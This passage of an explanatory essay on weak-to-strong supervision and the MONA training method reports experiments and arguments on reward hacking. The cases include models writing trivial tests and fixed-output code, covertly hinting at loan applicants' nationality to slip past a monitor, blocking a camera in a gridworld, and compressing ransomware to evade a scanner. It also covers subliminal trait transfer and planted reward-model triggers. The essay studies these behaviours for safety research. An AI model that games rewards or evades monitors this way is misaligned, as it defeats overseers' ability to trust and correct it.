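"Weak-to-Strong Search" used tuned and untuned versions of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to steer models as large as Llama-3-8B towards positive film reviews and better summaries. On a harder test, AlpacaEval 2, it used the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model and its untuned version. These raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct's win rate against GPT-4-Turbo from 34.4% to 37.9%, and GPT-3.5's from 16.0% to 20.1%, although the small models themselves won only about 10% of the time. The method doesn't need access to the large model's internal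 probabilities, so it also works on GPT-3.5.

Xie, Zhang and Gong (2026), in *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, do the same for *flow models*, which generate an image by starting from random noise and moving it towards a picture in many small steps. At each step the model computes a velocity, the direction in which to move the image. Their method, AlignGraft, adds the small pair's difference to the large model's velocity:

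v_new = v_large + *w* × (v_small,trained − v_small,untrained).

*w* sets the strength of the steering, and the sum plays the same role as multiplying probabilities in the formula for language models. Xie and colleagues report that steering improved a large version of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 on every reward they measured, and that the steered model could outperform the small trained model. The models must represent images in the same internal format, so the method works within a family of models but not for every pair of models.

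Neither method changes the large model itself. Its behaviour differs only while the small pair is selecting or adjusting its outputs, and it returns to its old behaviour without the pair. Both methods test whether a weaker model's preference is good enough to guide a stronger model on a new request, but not whether the stronger model would follow that preference on its own, which all three meanings of transfer require.

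### Where the supervisor's values come from

Developers need to know what a supervisor's values are before it passes them on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that a reward model's scores still depend on which language model it started from, even after preference training.

Researchers examined ten leading reward models, all built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They asked each model questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded its score for every token in the vocabulary as a possible answer. They used psychologists' word lists to compare words about *agency*, such as "success" and "skills", with words about *communion*, such as "love" and "friends". Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for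 questions about the worst thing ever.

The difference between Gemma-based and Llama-based models was moderate. The ten highest-scoring tokens included, on average, five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, and 3.7 and 2.3 respectively for Llama-based models. Both groups therefore favoured communion over agency, but the Llama-based models did so less strongly.

The same difference appeared in the probabilities that a small Llama and a small Gemma gave to such words before any preference training. Christian and colleagues also compared the instruction-tuned versions of the two models. They treated the Llama as if it were a trained version of the Gemma and calculated a weighted log-ratio between the two. "Freedom" was the most rewarded token, and "love" was second to last, ahead of only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "love" in all 21 pairings of different-sized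 models from the two families, and the gap generally widened with size.

They then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using the same preference data and settings. The gap between the two narrowed early, then stopped closing about a third of the way through training. It took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more to remove most of the difference. When they started from a third family, Qwen, a gap remained even after that many pairs. Another team's reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, perhaps because its training method deliberately preserved more of the original model.

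A developer who carefully chooses the preference data therefore controls only part of what the supervisor rewards. A hospital could train two supervisors on the same staff choices and get one that slightly favours individual achievement and another that slightly favours relationships. If none of the staff's choices depended on that difference, they might never reveal it.

Christian and colleagues argue that such biases would reach a model trained on the scores, since training favours whatever scores highest. Their main experiments measure the reward models but don't train another model on the scores. The experiments also use one-word answers, so the effect on a long plan could be larger or smaller.

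*Behavioral Canaries* (2026) measures how much of a bias planted in a reward model passes to the policy trained with it. The researchers trained the reward model on extra data to prefer a certain kind of response whenever an accompanying document contained a trigger. On two sets of documents, the trigger raised the reward for that response by 0.48 and 0.53. After reinforcement learning, the policy's bias was about 0.08 and 0.12, or 17–23% of the reward model's. *Behavioral Canaries* describes reinforcement learning as a lossy channel and attributes the loss to the KL penalty.

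The scorer gave each response a single score, and training rewarded the planted preference directly, so the experiment tests agreement in training. The percentage is unlikely to apply elsewhere, because the share of the preference that transfers depends on β. But the result shows that a preference can be strong in the scorer and weak in the model it trains, and good preferences would weaken as well as bad ones.

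### Fairness, robustness and privacy

Developers might want a supervisor to pass on general properties as well as particular preferences. *Generalizing Trust* (2025) tests whether four such properties transfer from a Pythia language model with 14 million parameters to one with 410 million that learns from its labels. The properties are fairness, robustness to data unlike the training data, robustness to inputs altered to cause mistakes, and privacy, which the researchers measure by how much training text they can extract from the model.

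When only the smaller model's training objective included a term for the property, only robustness to unfamiliar data showed a consistent trend from weak to strong. When both models' objectives included the term, fairness and both kinds of robustness showed the trend, but privacy still did not.

Lee had hoped to avoid much of the alignment tax by applying safety techniques only to the weak supervisor. These results are discouraging for that plan, because three of the four properties did not transfer reliably when only the weak model had the special training. When both models had it, the larger model's fairness could have come from its own training instead of the weak model's labels.

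The failure to transfer privacy is the least surprising. A model's labels need not depend on how much of its training text someone could extract from it, so a larger model could learn every label and still memorise its own training text. Fairness should be easier to transfer, because unfair treatment can change the labels directly.

The experiment is relevant to agreement in new situations, because a fair or robust model has to stay fair or robust on inputs nobody labelled. But its models are very small by current standards, and they learned from labels instead of having their own outputs scored. A supervisor that marked down unfair answers might do better.

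### Traits hidden in preferences

In the cases so far, the preference was visible in what the models wrote. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported *subliminal learning*, in which a trait passes through data that has no apparent connection with it. A model with a trait such as a liking for a certain animal generated sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those sequences acquired the same trait, even after the researchers had filtered the numbers.

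In that experiment, the second model learns from text the first one wrote. A supervisor that only gives scores produces no text for the stronger model to learn from, which might seem to rule out this kind of transfer.

Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether preferences alone are enough to transfer a trait. One copy of Qwen 2.5 7B wrote five continuations of a list of numbers. A second copy judged them under an instruction that it loved, for example, cats. The judge preferred the continuation whose probability this instruction raised most and rejected the one whose probability it raised least. The researchers then trained the first copy on these pairs with DPO, and another copy on the same pairs with the preferences reversed.

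After training, Magistrali and colleagues asked each model to name its favourite animal from a list. The model trained on the judge's preferences gave the judge's animal a higher probability than the reversed model did on 82% of the questions for cats and 96% for lions. For pandas it did so on 52%, which is about chance. The two models were trained on the same texts, so the difference between them comes from a single bit per pair. Magistrali and colleagues describe the channel itself as carrying one bit per sample, but choosing a best and a worst from five texts can carry up to log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits.

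The paper also claims that the effect grows when the process runs a second time. It did for all three animals when the researchers trained the model to write the preferred texts, but it shrank for all three when they used DPO.

In this experiment, the researchers calculated the judge's preferences from its internal probabilities. When they asked the judge to choose between two lists by letter, the effect became weak and erratic. Under the same kind of instruction, the model trained on the judge's choices beat the reversed one on 0% of questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas, so if anything the preference moved the wrong way. A judge with a bias trained into its weights did better for lions and pandas, but not for cats. The hospital supervisor gives a mark out of ten, which is closer to choosing a letter than to reporting internal probabilities.

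### Traits hidden in a score

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) come closer to the supervisor's situation by using reinforcement learning in which a judge gives each output a single number. They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, and in the main experiment a copy of each model served as its judge.

Kim and Choi gave the judge a preference for one animal, through either an instruction or extra training. The model being trained wrote lists of invented words or numbers and never saw the animal's name. Each list's score was the log probability the judge assigned to it. They ran every experiment in pairs that differed only in which animal the judge preferred, then compared how the two trained models' preferences had changed.

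The experiments covered 48 combinations of model, judge, animals and type of list. Of these, 17 showed transfer at a 5% false-discovery rate, always in the judge's direction. Six of the 17 used lists of only numbers. To confirm the cause, a test on two combinations replaced each judge's score with the average of both judges' scores, which removed only the difference between the judges. The trained models changed as much as before overall, but the transfer disappeared.

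The effects were small, typically changing the relative probability of two animal names by about 7% between the paired runs. When the models answered questions freely, their choices shifted in only two combinations, and those shifts were not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

Part of the effect comes from having the animal's name in the judge's instructions, whatever attitude they give the judge towards the animal. Judges told that they loved an animal tended to favour invented words that shared letters with its name, or numbers that the name happened to bias them towards. Much of the number bias remained when the judge was told that it hated the animal. Training transferred the preference in five of six combinations when the judge was told that it loved the animal, in three when it was told that it hated the animal, and in two when it was only given text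 about the animal.

Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with traits that matter more for safety. They told each judge that it liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers, and again let it score only lists of words or numbers. At the end of training, six of the twelve combinations showed a shift. Four moved towards the judge's preference and two moved against it. In one of the two that moved against it, the trained model's measured preference became more polite after training with a judge that liked rudeness, although the model's choices between two given answers moved towards rudeness. The largest shifts in choices were about one percentage point.

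These experiments test a form of agreement in new situations, since the model trains on lists and then answers questions about itself. Every disposition came from a judge's instructions rather than its considered view of the lists. If good traits transferred equally well, a supervisor's patience or honesty might pass to the model through the supervisor's scores for spreadsheets. But the direction of the shift can depend on chance features of the trained model's weights, so nobody could rely on this transfer to instil the right values.

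Kim and Choi suggest testing for unwanted transfer before training starts. Developers can check whether a trait changes the judge's scores on the model's own outputs, and whether the outputs the judge favours would push the model towards the trait. This check ruled out transfer in three of the twelve safety combinations, which then showed none, and correctly predicted the starting direction of the other nine. Developers still have to name each trait they want to check for.

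### Whether the two models must be related

A supervisor weaker than the model it scores is necessarily a different model from it. Kim and Choi replaced each judge with a model from the other family, and in some combinations with an 8-billion-parameter model from either family. The trait still affected the new judges' scores, but it favoured different outputs. Its effects on the new and original judges' scores had a correlation of at most 0.12. No combination with a new judge met the standard for transfer. Kim and Choi caution that an effect they did not detect may still exist.

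Most of the replacement judges were larger than the model in training. Only Llama-3.2-1B, which judged Qwen3-1.7B, was weaker, and only slightly. Magistrali and colleagues used only pairs of identical models and left other pairings to future work. This evidence suggests that a hidden trait is less likely to pass to a stronger model from a weak supervisor than from a copy of the stronger model, even when the supervisor is from the same family.

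Preferences about the content of a text depend less on such accidents. Zhou and colleagues' small GPT-2 models could steer Llama models, even though the two families split text into tokens differently, because both can write a positive film review. A supervisor's preference against lying should likewise transfer between model families if the supervisor can recognise a lie.

Related models bring a different problem, which is that a judge may favour text like its own. Magistrali and colleagues list this *self-preference* among the known faults of language-model judges, along with favouring text that resembles their training data. Kim and Choi's scores show an extreme version. Each judge was a copy of the model being trained and scored text by its probability, so the part of the score that the paired judges shared had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the model's own probabilities. Most of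 the reward therefore went to whatever the model was already likely to write. A supervisor that gives written marks won't necessarily behave this way, but developers who choose one from the stronger model's family should check whether it gives higher marks to familiar phrasing.

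## Approval given before results are known

In most of the experiments so far, the model gets feedback on one complete output. Many tasks take several steps, so developers have to decide whether rewards from later steps should count towards earlier ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning counts them, but MONA, the method that Lee's proposal generalises, uses an overseer's expectations instead. MONA is the best-tested form of the idea that results should affect a model's training only through someone's prediction of them.

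Suppose the hospital has the stronger model migrate its patient database in two steps. The model first writes ten checks for the copied records, and the supervisor rates them. It then copies the records, and a program rewards it for the share of its checks that the copy passes. If the model writes ten varied checks, the supervisor rates them 0.7 and a typical copy passes 60% of them. The model could instead write the same check ten times, confirming that a particular patient is in the new database. The supervisor rates this 0.6 because it looks slightly odd, but any copy that includes the patient passes every check.

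Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the rewards from both steps. The total is 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3 for the varied checks and 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.6 for the repeated check, so training favours the repeated check. MONA trains the first step only on that step's rating, so it favours the varied checks, which are rated 0.7 against 0.6. The supervisor gives the same ratings under both methods, and neither method requires it to realise that the repeated check makes the second step trivial.

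In symbols, ordinary training favours the action *a*₁ in situation *s*₁ that maximises

*r*(*s*₁, *a*₁) + E[γ*r*(*s*₂, *a*₂) + γ²*r*(*s*₃, *a*₃) + …],

where E means the expected value and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. MONA favours the action that maximises

*r*_I(*s*₁, *a*₁) + *r*_A(*s*₁, *a*₁).

Here *r*_I is the immediate reward and *r*_A is the approval. The optimisation is *myopic*, or short-sighted, because it includes no later reward, but the overseer looks ahead when giving approval, so the approval is *non-myopic*. Setting γ to 0 in the first expression would make training just as myopic, but without approval the model would have no reason to take a step that helps only later, such as writing checks.

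The change to the training program is small. After the model finishes a task, the program splits the record into separate one-step tasks, adds the approval to each step's reward, and applies the usual policy gradient.

### Hacks that need more than one step

The repeated check is an example of *multi-step reward hacking*. Farquhar and colleagues define this as an undesired strategy that earns a high total reward and needs at least two steps to do so, none of which is enough alone. The repeated check earns nothing extra unless a careless copy then passes it, and a careless copy would fail a varied set of checks. In *single-step reward hacking*, one undesired action earns a high reward by itself. A step ends when the model receives a reward or some response it could react to, so a step can be as short as clicking a mouse or as long as writing a report.

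In an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP (Filan, 2025), David Lindner, who helped develop MONA, gave two reasons why he worries more about multi-step reward hacking than the single-step kind. The first is that ten steps offer many more ways to trick an overseer than one does. The second is that a long series of steps can lead gradually into situations that people do not understand, where they may trust the measured reward more than their own judgment. Early steps can also weaken the evaluation of later ones, as the repeated check does.

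### Why a hidden hack earns nothing

Farquhar and colleagues make the argument precise using *control incentives*. An agent has a control incentive over something if directly controlling it could increase what the agent's training maximises. These incentives can be found with a diagram in which arrows run from each action, situation and reward to everything it affects. The agent has a control incentive over a thing exactly when some path of arrows runs from the agent's action, through that thing, to a reward that counts for that action.

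In the hospital, one such path runs from the list of checks through the copying step to the share of checks passed. Ordinary training counts that share when it updates the first step, so the model has an incentive to write checks that are easy to pass. Under MONA, the path still exists, but the share no longer counts when the first step is updated. The proof of Theorem 3.1 in the MONA paper applies this reasoning to a task of any length. A MONA agent has a control incentive over the immediate reward, the approval and the situation its action immediately produces, but not over any later situation or reward. An ordinary agent also has a control incentive over all the later situations and rewards.

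The proof holds whether or not the overseer could recognise the hack. A hidden advantage that appears three steps later does not affect the update for the first step unless the overseer expected it and rewarded it in advance.

The theorem describes incentives, and Farquhar and colleagues say it doesn't guarantee behaviour. An agent might take the first step of a hack by accident, because the step looks good for ordinary reasons, and could then exploit the situation. They also construct a small example in which an agent trained to look one step ahead earns a total reward of 91, while one trained to look two steps ahead earns −91, so longer foresight doesn't always bring more reward. The theorem also treats each decision separately, but a language model uses the same weights for every step, so training on the second step may change how the model handles the first in ways that the diagram leaves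 out.

### A model that writes its own tests

The first of three main experiments closely resembles the hospital example. Farquhar and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, solve short Python programming problems. In the first step, the model wrote ten tests, each with an input and the output that correct code should return. A frozen copy of the same model then rated the tests, giving each 1 point if the input was valid and the expected output correct, 0.3 if only one of these was true, and 0 otherwise. Its instructions did not include checking whether the tests covered the problem. In the second step, the original model wrote the code, and its reward was the fraction of its own tests that the code passed, minus a small penalty for length.

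Gemini already solved such problems too well for training to show much improvement, so the researchers lowered its starting performance by instructing it to act as a bad programmer and write an incorrect solution. They say this probably subtly affected what the model tried and learned.

The researchers trained the model ten times with each method. Ordinary training reached a higher measured reward than MONA, but the resulting code did worse on a separate set of high-quality tests not used in training.

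After 300 to 400 training steps, both methods had made the model a better programmer, but the tests it wrote already differed. One problem asked for code to capitalise the first and last letter of every word in a text. Apart from an empty text, the ordinarily trained model tested only single words, while the MONA model also tested whole sentences. By about 500 steps, ordinary training was clearly producing the hack. When asked to sort a list, the ordinarily trained model wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model called Python's sorting function. Later in training, the ordinarily trained model settled on code that always returned one fixed value.

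The rating for the tests counted for only a tenth as much as the reward for the code. Under ordinary training, a model could have lost its entire rating, worth 0.1, and still earned a higher total reward if its code then passed more than an additional tenth of the tests. Writing trivial but correct tests reduced its reward by much less than 0.1. Under MONA, no gain in the second step can make up for even a slightly lower rating in the first.

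Filan questioned whether the short-sighted training was what kept the model from writing trivial tests. A trivial test can be correct, so an overseer that checks only for correctness would give ten trivial tests full marks. MONA would give the model no reason to avoid them, and they are the easiest kind to write. Lindner replied that the model did not start out writing such tests and that MONA would not push it towards them. But he thought the main reason was probably that the rater slightly favoured fuller tests, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The researchers never ran a version that rewarded correctness alone. Lindner defended the rater as a reasonable stand-in for a person who finds ten identical tests odd but can't say exactly what is wrong.

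In the hospital example, this preference is the gap between 0.7 and 0.6. If the supervisor rated both lists 0.7, MONA's updates would favour neither, and the outcome would depend on which list the model already tended to write. If the supervisor rated the list with the repeated check 0.75, perhaps because it was easier to read, MONA would teach the model to repeat the check. If Lindner's explanation is correct, it is encouraging for a weak supervisor, because even a slight, unrequested preference would be enough to keep the model away from a hack the supervisor did not recognise.

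### Nationality hidden in a loan summary

In the second experiment, the loan task, the model removes the applicant's nationality from each application, then accepts or rejects it from the rewritten text alone. Farquhar and colleagues generated the applications so that the correct answer was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. Whether the applicant's income exceeded their expenses predicted the correct answer only 70% of the time.

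A correct decision received a reward of 1 and an incorrect one −1. A model that decides only from income and expenses averages 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, the best it can do without using nationality. A consistently higher average means that nationality is affecting the decisions in some way. The monitor that penalised mentions of nationality was a frozen copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash and could subtract up to 1 point.

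In five runs of each method, the ordinarily trained model's reward exceeded 0.4, and the MONA model's came close. The average penalty stayed below 0.002 for both, so the monitor did not distinguish between them. To find out what the decisions depended on, the researchers swapped only the nationality in each application and kept the same answer as correct. The ordinarily trained model's reward fell sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed.

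The ordinarily trained model had covertly signaled the applicant's nationality through its tone. It called a Welsh teacher's debt-to-income ratio very low when the teacher had an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, but warned that the same figures left an otherwise identical English teacher very little disposable income. In other applications, it made the applicant look worse by dwelling on missing information, such as credit history, which none of the applications included.

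A gloomy summary would put off almost any reader, so the hack might not require two coordinated steps. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by having a frozen copy of the original model make decisions from the summaries. Early in ordinary training, the frozen copy did nearly as well as the trained model, which suggests a simple hack that relied on how the original model already read such summaries. Later, the trained model did much better than the frozen copy because its two steps had adapted to each other. In both phases, the reward for hinting came only with the decision, so under MONA it never reinforced the summary.

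The accidental run described earlier rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinarily trained model still only hinted at it, even though naming it would have earned a higher reward. The penalty therefore didn't cause the model to hide nationality in its tone.

The MONA model likewise wrote neutral summaries because it already wrote that way, and MONA gave it no incentive to change. The summaries are good evidence that MONA removes a harmful pressure, but not that the model acquired a preference from its overseer.

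### The blocked camera

The third experiment uses no language model. In Camera Dropbox, an agent moves around a four-by-four grid and can push two boxes towards a hole in one corner. A camera watches the hole and ends the game when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes in and loses 0.01 with each move. The researchers want it to push in one box, but it can earn nearly twice as much by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing in both.

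Farquhar and colleagues calculate the approval by first working out the best way to play if a second box costs a point instead of earning one. The approval for a move is the value of the resulting position to a player who follows this policy. This overseer has exactly the right aim and perfect foresight, which is much more than anyone can expect of a supervisor on a real task.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the original team's released data. A small neural network trained with ordinary reinforcement learning hacked the reward in 91.5% of cases and played as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, it hacked in 0.0% and played as intended in 99.9%. Heath did not repeat the full training, so these figures describe the original result more exactly but don't independently confirm it.

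The grid also shows what the theorem doesn't guarantee. MONA only removes the agent's reason to block the camera and leave the second box next to the hole. If something else had already done both, an agent trained one step at a time would probably still push the box in, because that move earns a point immediately.

MONA might also work because short-sighted agents rarely come across the hack. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training from a network that already blocked the camera every time. The network unlearned the hack and began to play as intended after about as many training steps as a new network needed. They ran the experiment three times and plotted the run with the highest measured reward, but report that all three looked similar.

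In the loan task, a reversed reward barely affected an existing habit, while here training removed one completely. This is likely because a small network on a small grid tries the alternatives often enough for their rewards to affect what it learns, whereas the language model seldom mentioned nationality. MONA can weaken a bad habit if the model sometimes behaves differently and the overseer prefers that behavior.

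A further experiment was inconclusive. Two language models with private limits bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the winner earned the difference between its limit and the price. Each model had the higher limit in half of the auctions, so both could profit over the series if they let the one with the higher limit win for a penny. The researchers expected the models to learn to do this under ordinary reinforcement learning but not under MONA. During ordinary training the models did try to coordinate, for example by opening at 0.0001 to signal a high limit and at 0.01 to signal a low one. But they always went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. The researchers suspect a problem with the training setup. Because the coordination didn't last under ordinary training, the experiment couldn't test whether MONA prevents it.

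### Noisy approval and longer horizons

Farquhar and colleagues also used the grid to vary the quality of the overseer's foresight and the *optimisation horizon*, which is the number of future steps whose rewards count in training. MONA has a horizon of 1, and ordinary reinforcement learning has a horizon as long as the task. Training can also use a horizon in between, counting the rewards for several steps and using approval for whatever comes after them.

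With perfect foresight, a horizon of 1 gave the intended behaviour, and longer horizons made the agent block the camera more often. The researchers then added random noise to the approval. With more noise, the agent failed more often to get even one box into the hole at short horizons, and it needed a longer horizon to succeed. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave strong performance without hacking.

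The largest noise reported in this comparison has a standard deviation of 0.9. Since a box is worth 1 point, the random error is nearly as large as the difference between success and failure. Without any approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to learn the task at all, but it avoided the hack better than with very noisy approval. An overseer that is wrong often enough can therefore make the agent less safe than having no overseer.

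Random noise is also a fairly mild error, because it is no more likely to favour the hack than any other move. A language model that rates plans makes the same mistakes repeatedly, and a capable model could learn to write plans that trigger them. These experiments show how MONA performs when the overseer's errors are random, but not when they are predictable.

In a version of the grid with four partly see-through boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes the hack required, the longer the horizon could be before the agent learned it. Developers could use this relationship to choose a horizon if they knew how complicated the easiest hack was, but on a real task they would have to guess, preferably cautiously.

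### What passes from the overseer to the model

MONA passes on safety by keeping the model's plans among those the overseer expects to turn out well. Farquhar and colleagues contrast this with other oversight research, which is meant to widen the range of strategies that human experts can understand, while MONA is meant to keep the agent within that range. If a weaker model replaces the overseer, as Lee suggested, the plans stay among those the weaker model expects to turn out well.

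Approving each step of a plan before its results are known is a form of agreement in training. It can exclude a harmful strategy that the overseer wouldn't recognise as harmful, because an unfamiliar strategy earns no approval for advantages the overseer can't see. But the approval depends on the overseer's expectations, including mistaken ones.

How much the overseer must understand depends on what it predicts. In the most cautious version Farquhar and colleagues discuss, the overseer predicts whether a step would help if it had to finish the task itself. The hospital's supervisor would then approve a list of checks only if it could use the list in its own migration. They consider this too restrictive for most purposes, since judging a plan is usually easier than devising it and carrying it out. They generally prefer the version used in their main experiments, in which the overseer predicts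 how useful a step will be if the model continues, without seeing what the model does next. Both versions keep approval separate from results, which matters because the hack returned when they let another model finish the loan task and scored the outcome.

Even under the cautious version, the stronger model can outperform the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval exactly equals the reward the overseer would earn from the new situation onward, a perfectly trained MONA model earns at least as much as the overseer would from any starting point. At each step, the model can take whichever action leaves the overseer best placed to continue, which is never worse than the action the overseer would have taken. Over many steps, these gains can add up to a large improvement. If the approval instead reflects the best possible way of finishing the task, MONA training produces the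 best possible policy.

Both results assume exact predictions and perfect training, and they concern the reward developers measure, which may differ from what the developers want. The results do show that a weaker supervisor could in principle train a model to outperform it, if the supervisor can accurately judge how good a situation is. None of the experiments tested this with a weaker supervisor. In both language-model experiments, a frozen copy of the model being trained gave the ratings.

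### Flattery within a single step

MONA does not prevent single-step hacks. In the programming task, the model sometimes used the if-else trick mentioned earlier, which passes even a good set of tests. Lindner told Filan that this happened more often under ordinary training than under MONA, although he did not know why. He also said that the penalty on long code kept the trick from spreading, but someone had to know about the hack to choose that remedy. MONA reduces the problem of multi-step hacks to that of single-step hacks, which Farquhar and colleagues expect people to detect and fix more easily.

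MONA's protection therefore depends on the size of each step. If the hospital treats the whole migration as one step, the supervisor has to find every trick in a single long plan, and MONA offers no protection. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately, and smaller, by a safe margin, than the model would need to do unacceptable harm. A very capable model might need very short steps, and they say nobody knows how short. A weaker supervisor can evaluate less at a time, so it would need even shorter steps.

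Under Theorem 3.1, the model still has a control incentive over the overseer's approval, so it can also gain by making a step look more promising than it is. Having the model explain each step before the overseer rates it would help the overseer recognise good ideas. But Farquhar and colleagues warn that explanations can make single-step hacking more likely, since the model can also earn approval by being persuasive.

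Filan described a related objection that the AI researcher Richard Ngo raised in 2020. An overseer who rates a step imagines what will follow, and can be wrong about it. Suppose a model is writing a book and the overseer, after reading the first paragraph, imagines that the book will sell well. The finished book would be propaganda in favour of AI, but the overseer either fails to notice this or has already been won over. The approval then rewards the first step of a harmful long-term plan, even though training uses no results from after that step. MONA prevents the model from being rewarded for results the overseer didn't foresee, but the model can still be rewarded for good results that the overseer wrongly predicted.

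An automatic check can have the same weakness. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that makes money by sending ransomware, while a scanner searches its outgoing files for malicious code. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent might learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. They argue that a MONA agent would not, because compression wouldn't look any more useful to the overseer. Their argument is convincing if the scanner only acts later. But if the scanner's verdict lowers the reward for the step that sends the code, compression raises that step's reward, so MONA would favour it too.

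### Good strategies that nobody foresees

MONA also excludes good strategies that the overseer cannot foresee. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol, which at first looked like a blunder to top players, who later recognised it as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn, since human overseers could not have predicted how useful it would be. For the same reason, the hospital's supervisor gave a low score to the calendar plan that would have moved every department.

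In Go, the rules define winning exactly, so a baffling move that wins is a good move. In most work, though, the reward only approximates what people want. A baffling plan with a high reward might be a discovery, or it might lead to a situation where the reward no longer tracks what people want, and the overseer often can't tell which. MONA avoids these failures but also loses the discoveries, so its value depends on how likely each is and how much each matters.

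Farquhar and colleagues judged in 2025 that MONA was not yet worth its drawbacks. They recommended better monitoring instead for the systems of the time, because developers could still detect most hacks and correct the reward before any serious harm. They made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and nobody trusts the monitor to catch them all. They compared training a model against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the most resistant bacteria to multiply.

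## Freezing the supervisor or training it on results

In the language-model experiments with MONA, the model that gave the ratings stayed frozen. Lee wanted the supervisor to keep learning which ideas work, so that it could eventually reward a good plan it would at first have rated poorly. An early commenter on the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues argued that the proposal has problems whether or not developers train the supervisor.

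If developers train the supervisor to solve the task, it learns to accept whatever the stronger model advises and no longer limits what that model can do. If they freeze the supervisor and train the stronger model only to convince it, they probably lose the capability gains that reinforcement learning can bring. The reply called the problem with training "pretty fatal" but described the problem with freezing as a rule of thumb that further thought might overturn.

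### What a frozen supervisor misses

The objection to freezing is weaker than it sounds, because a frozen supervisor can still recognise a good plan that it couldn't have written, and training on its scores makes such plans more common. One of the MONA researchers pointed out in the comments that true performance rose in both language-model experiments, even though the rater never changed. But the researcher added that part of the gain came from feedback that no AI supplied, such as whether the code passed its tests and whether the loan decision was correct. The experiments therefore don't show how much the model would have improved from a frozen supervisor's scores alone.

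If the supervisor is wrong about something, freezing it makes the error permanent. The hospital's supervisor gives 0.3 to plan C, the incomprehensible calendar plan that would move every department, and once frozen, it will never change that score.

A frozen supervisor can still see some of what happens. Another reply in the thread describes an agent booking a restaurant table. The agent clicks on "Menu" instead of "Book", and an inattentive overseer approves. The overseer can see the history, so it should then approve going back and clicking on "Book", and the agent books the table after a few wasted clicks. The same reply recommends also showing the overseer the immediate consequence of each click, to avoid many simple errors. This gives up little safety, because a MONA agent already has an incentive to control the situation its step immediately produces. But it wouldn't help plan C, whose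 benefits appear only weeks later.

### Whether training removes the constraint

In response to the other objection, Lee correctly said that uniform approval would teach the stronger model nothing. Training the supervisor on results also provides some self-correction. If the stronger model begins to produce impressive nonsense, the supervisor's own results get worse, and further training on results should make the supervisor more selective.

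But a supervisor trained on results won't necessarily approve every plan. It could become very good at predicting which plans will succeed and score them accordingly. Its scores would then differ between plans, and the stronger model would learn a great deal from them, but they would carry the same information as the results. Plan B, which involves lying to the departments, would get 0.9, and plan C would get 1.0. Lee's answer refutes the claim that the supervisor will approve plans indiscriminately, but it doesn't address a supervisor that scores plans accurately but only by how likely they are to succeed.

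Lee conceded that an infinitely powerful supervisor that cared only about reward would keep rewarding the stronger model until that model's advice maximised the supervisor's own reward, and would then follow the advice exactly. Lee was relying on real supervisors being less extreme, since a supervisor trained with only a little reinforcement learning should keep most of its original values.

A sceptic in the thread replied that a lightly trained supervisor would end up motivated partly by long-term reward and partly by its initial values, with "no guarantee on exactly what it does". The sceptic also pointed out that training on results rewards the supervisor for what it decides to do, not for how it scores the stronger model, so in principle it could make excellent decisions and still give meaningless scores. Developers would need to connect its scores to its decisions, for example by training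 it to predict whether each plan will succeed.

So the argument depends on the reason for trusting the supervisor. Lee later called the proposal a possible backup in case MONA proves too weak. In a note added to the original comment, Lee was no longer sure about training the supervisor by reinforcement learning over many steps, and suggested something safer, such as HCH. In HCH, a judge answers a hard question by passing parts of it to copies of itself.

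### How much weight results can have

The hospital's three plans show how quickly a mixture of judgment and results can change what training favours. Let *w* now stand for the weight on the actual result:

mixed score = (1 − *w*) × supervisor's score + *w* × result.

At *w* = 0 the supervisor is frozen, and at *w* = 1 it predicts results perfectly. The formula also covers the case where developers leave the supervisor alone and add real results to the reward themselves. The honest plan A scores 0.6 at every weight, because the supervisor predicted its result correctly and deducted nothing for its methods. Plan B scores 0.2 + 0.7*w* and plan C scores 0.3 + 0.7*w*. Plan C overtakes the honest plan at *w* = 3/7 (about 0.43), and plan B overtakes it at *w* = 4/7 (about 0.57).

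The table applies the earlier formula for the trained model, with the same starting probabilities and β = 0.1.

| Weight on the result | Scores of A, B and C | Honest plan A | Deceptive plan B | Incomprehensible plan C | Departments switching, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60, 0.20, 0.30 | 94% | 3% | 3% | 62% |
| 0.2 | 0.60, 0.34, 0.44 | 79% | 10% | 11% | 67% |
| 3/7 (0.43) | 0.60, 0.50, 0.60 | 44% | 27% | 29% | 80% |
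| 4/7 (0.57) | 0.60, 0.60, 0.70 | 22% | 37% | 40% | 87% |
| 1 | 0.60, 0.90, 1.00 | 1% | 47% | 51% | 95% |

Lying becomes common well before the deceptive plan outscores the honest one. When plan C's score rises to match plan A's, the model already lies in 27% of its plans. A developer who looked only at which plan scores highest would miss this.

In general, a plan that the supervisor likes less but that gets better results takes the lead when *w* exceeds

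*d* / (*d* + *g*),

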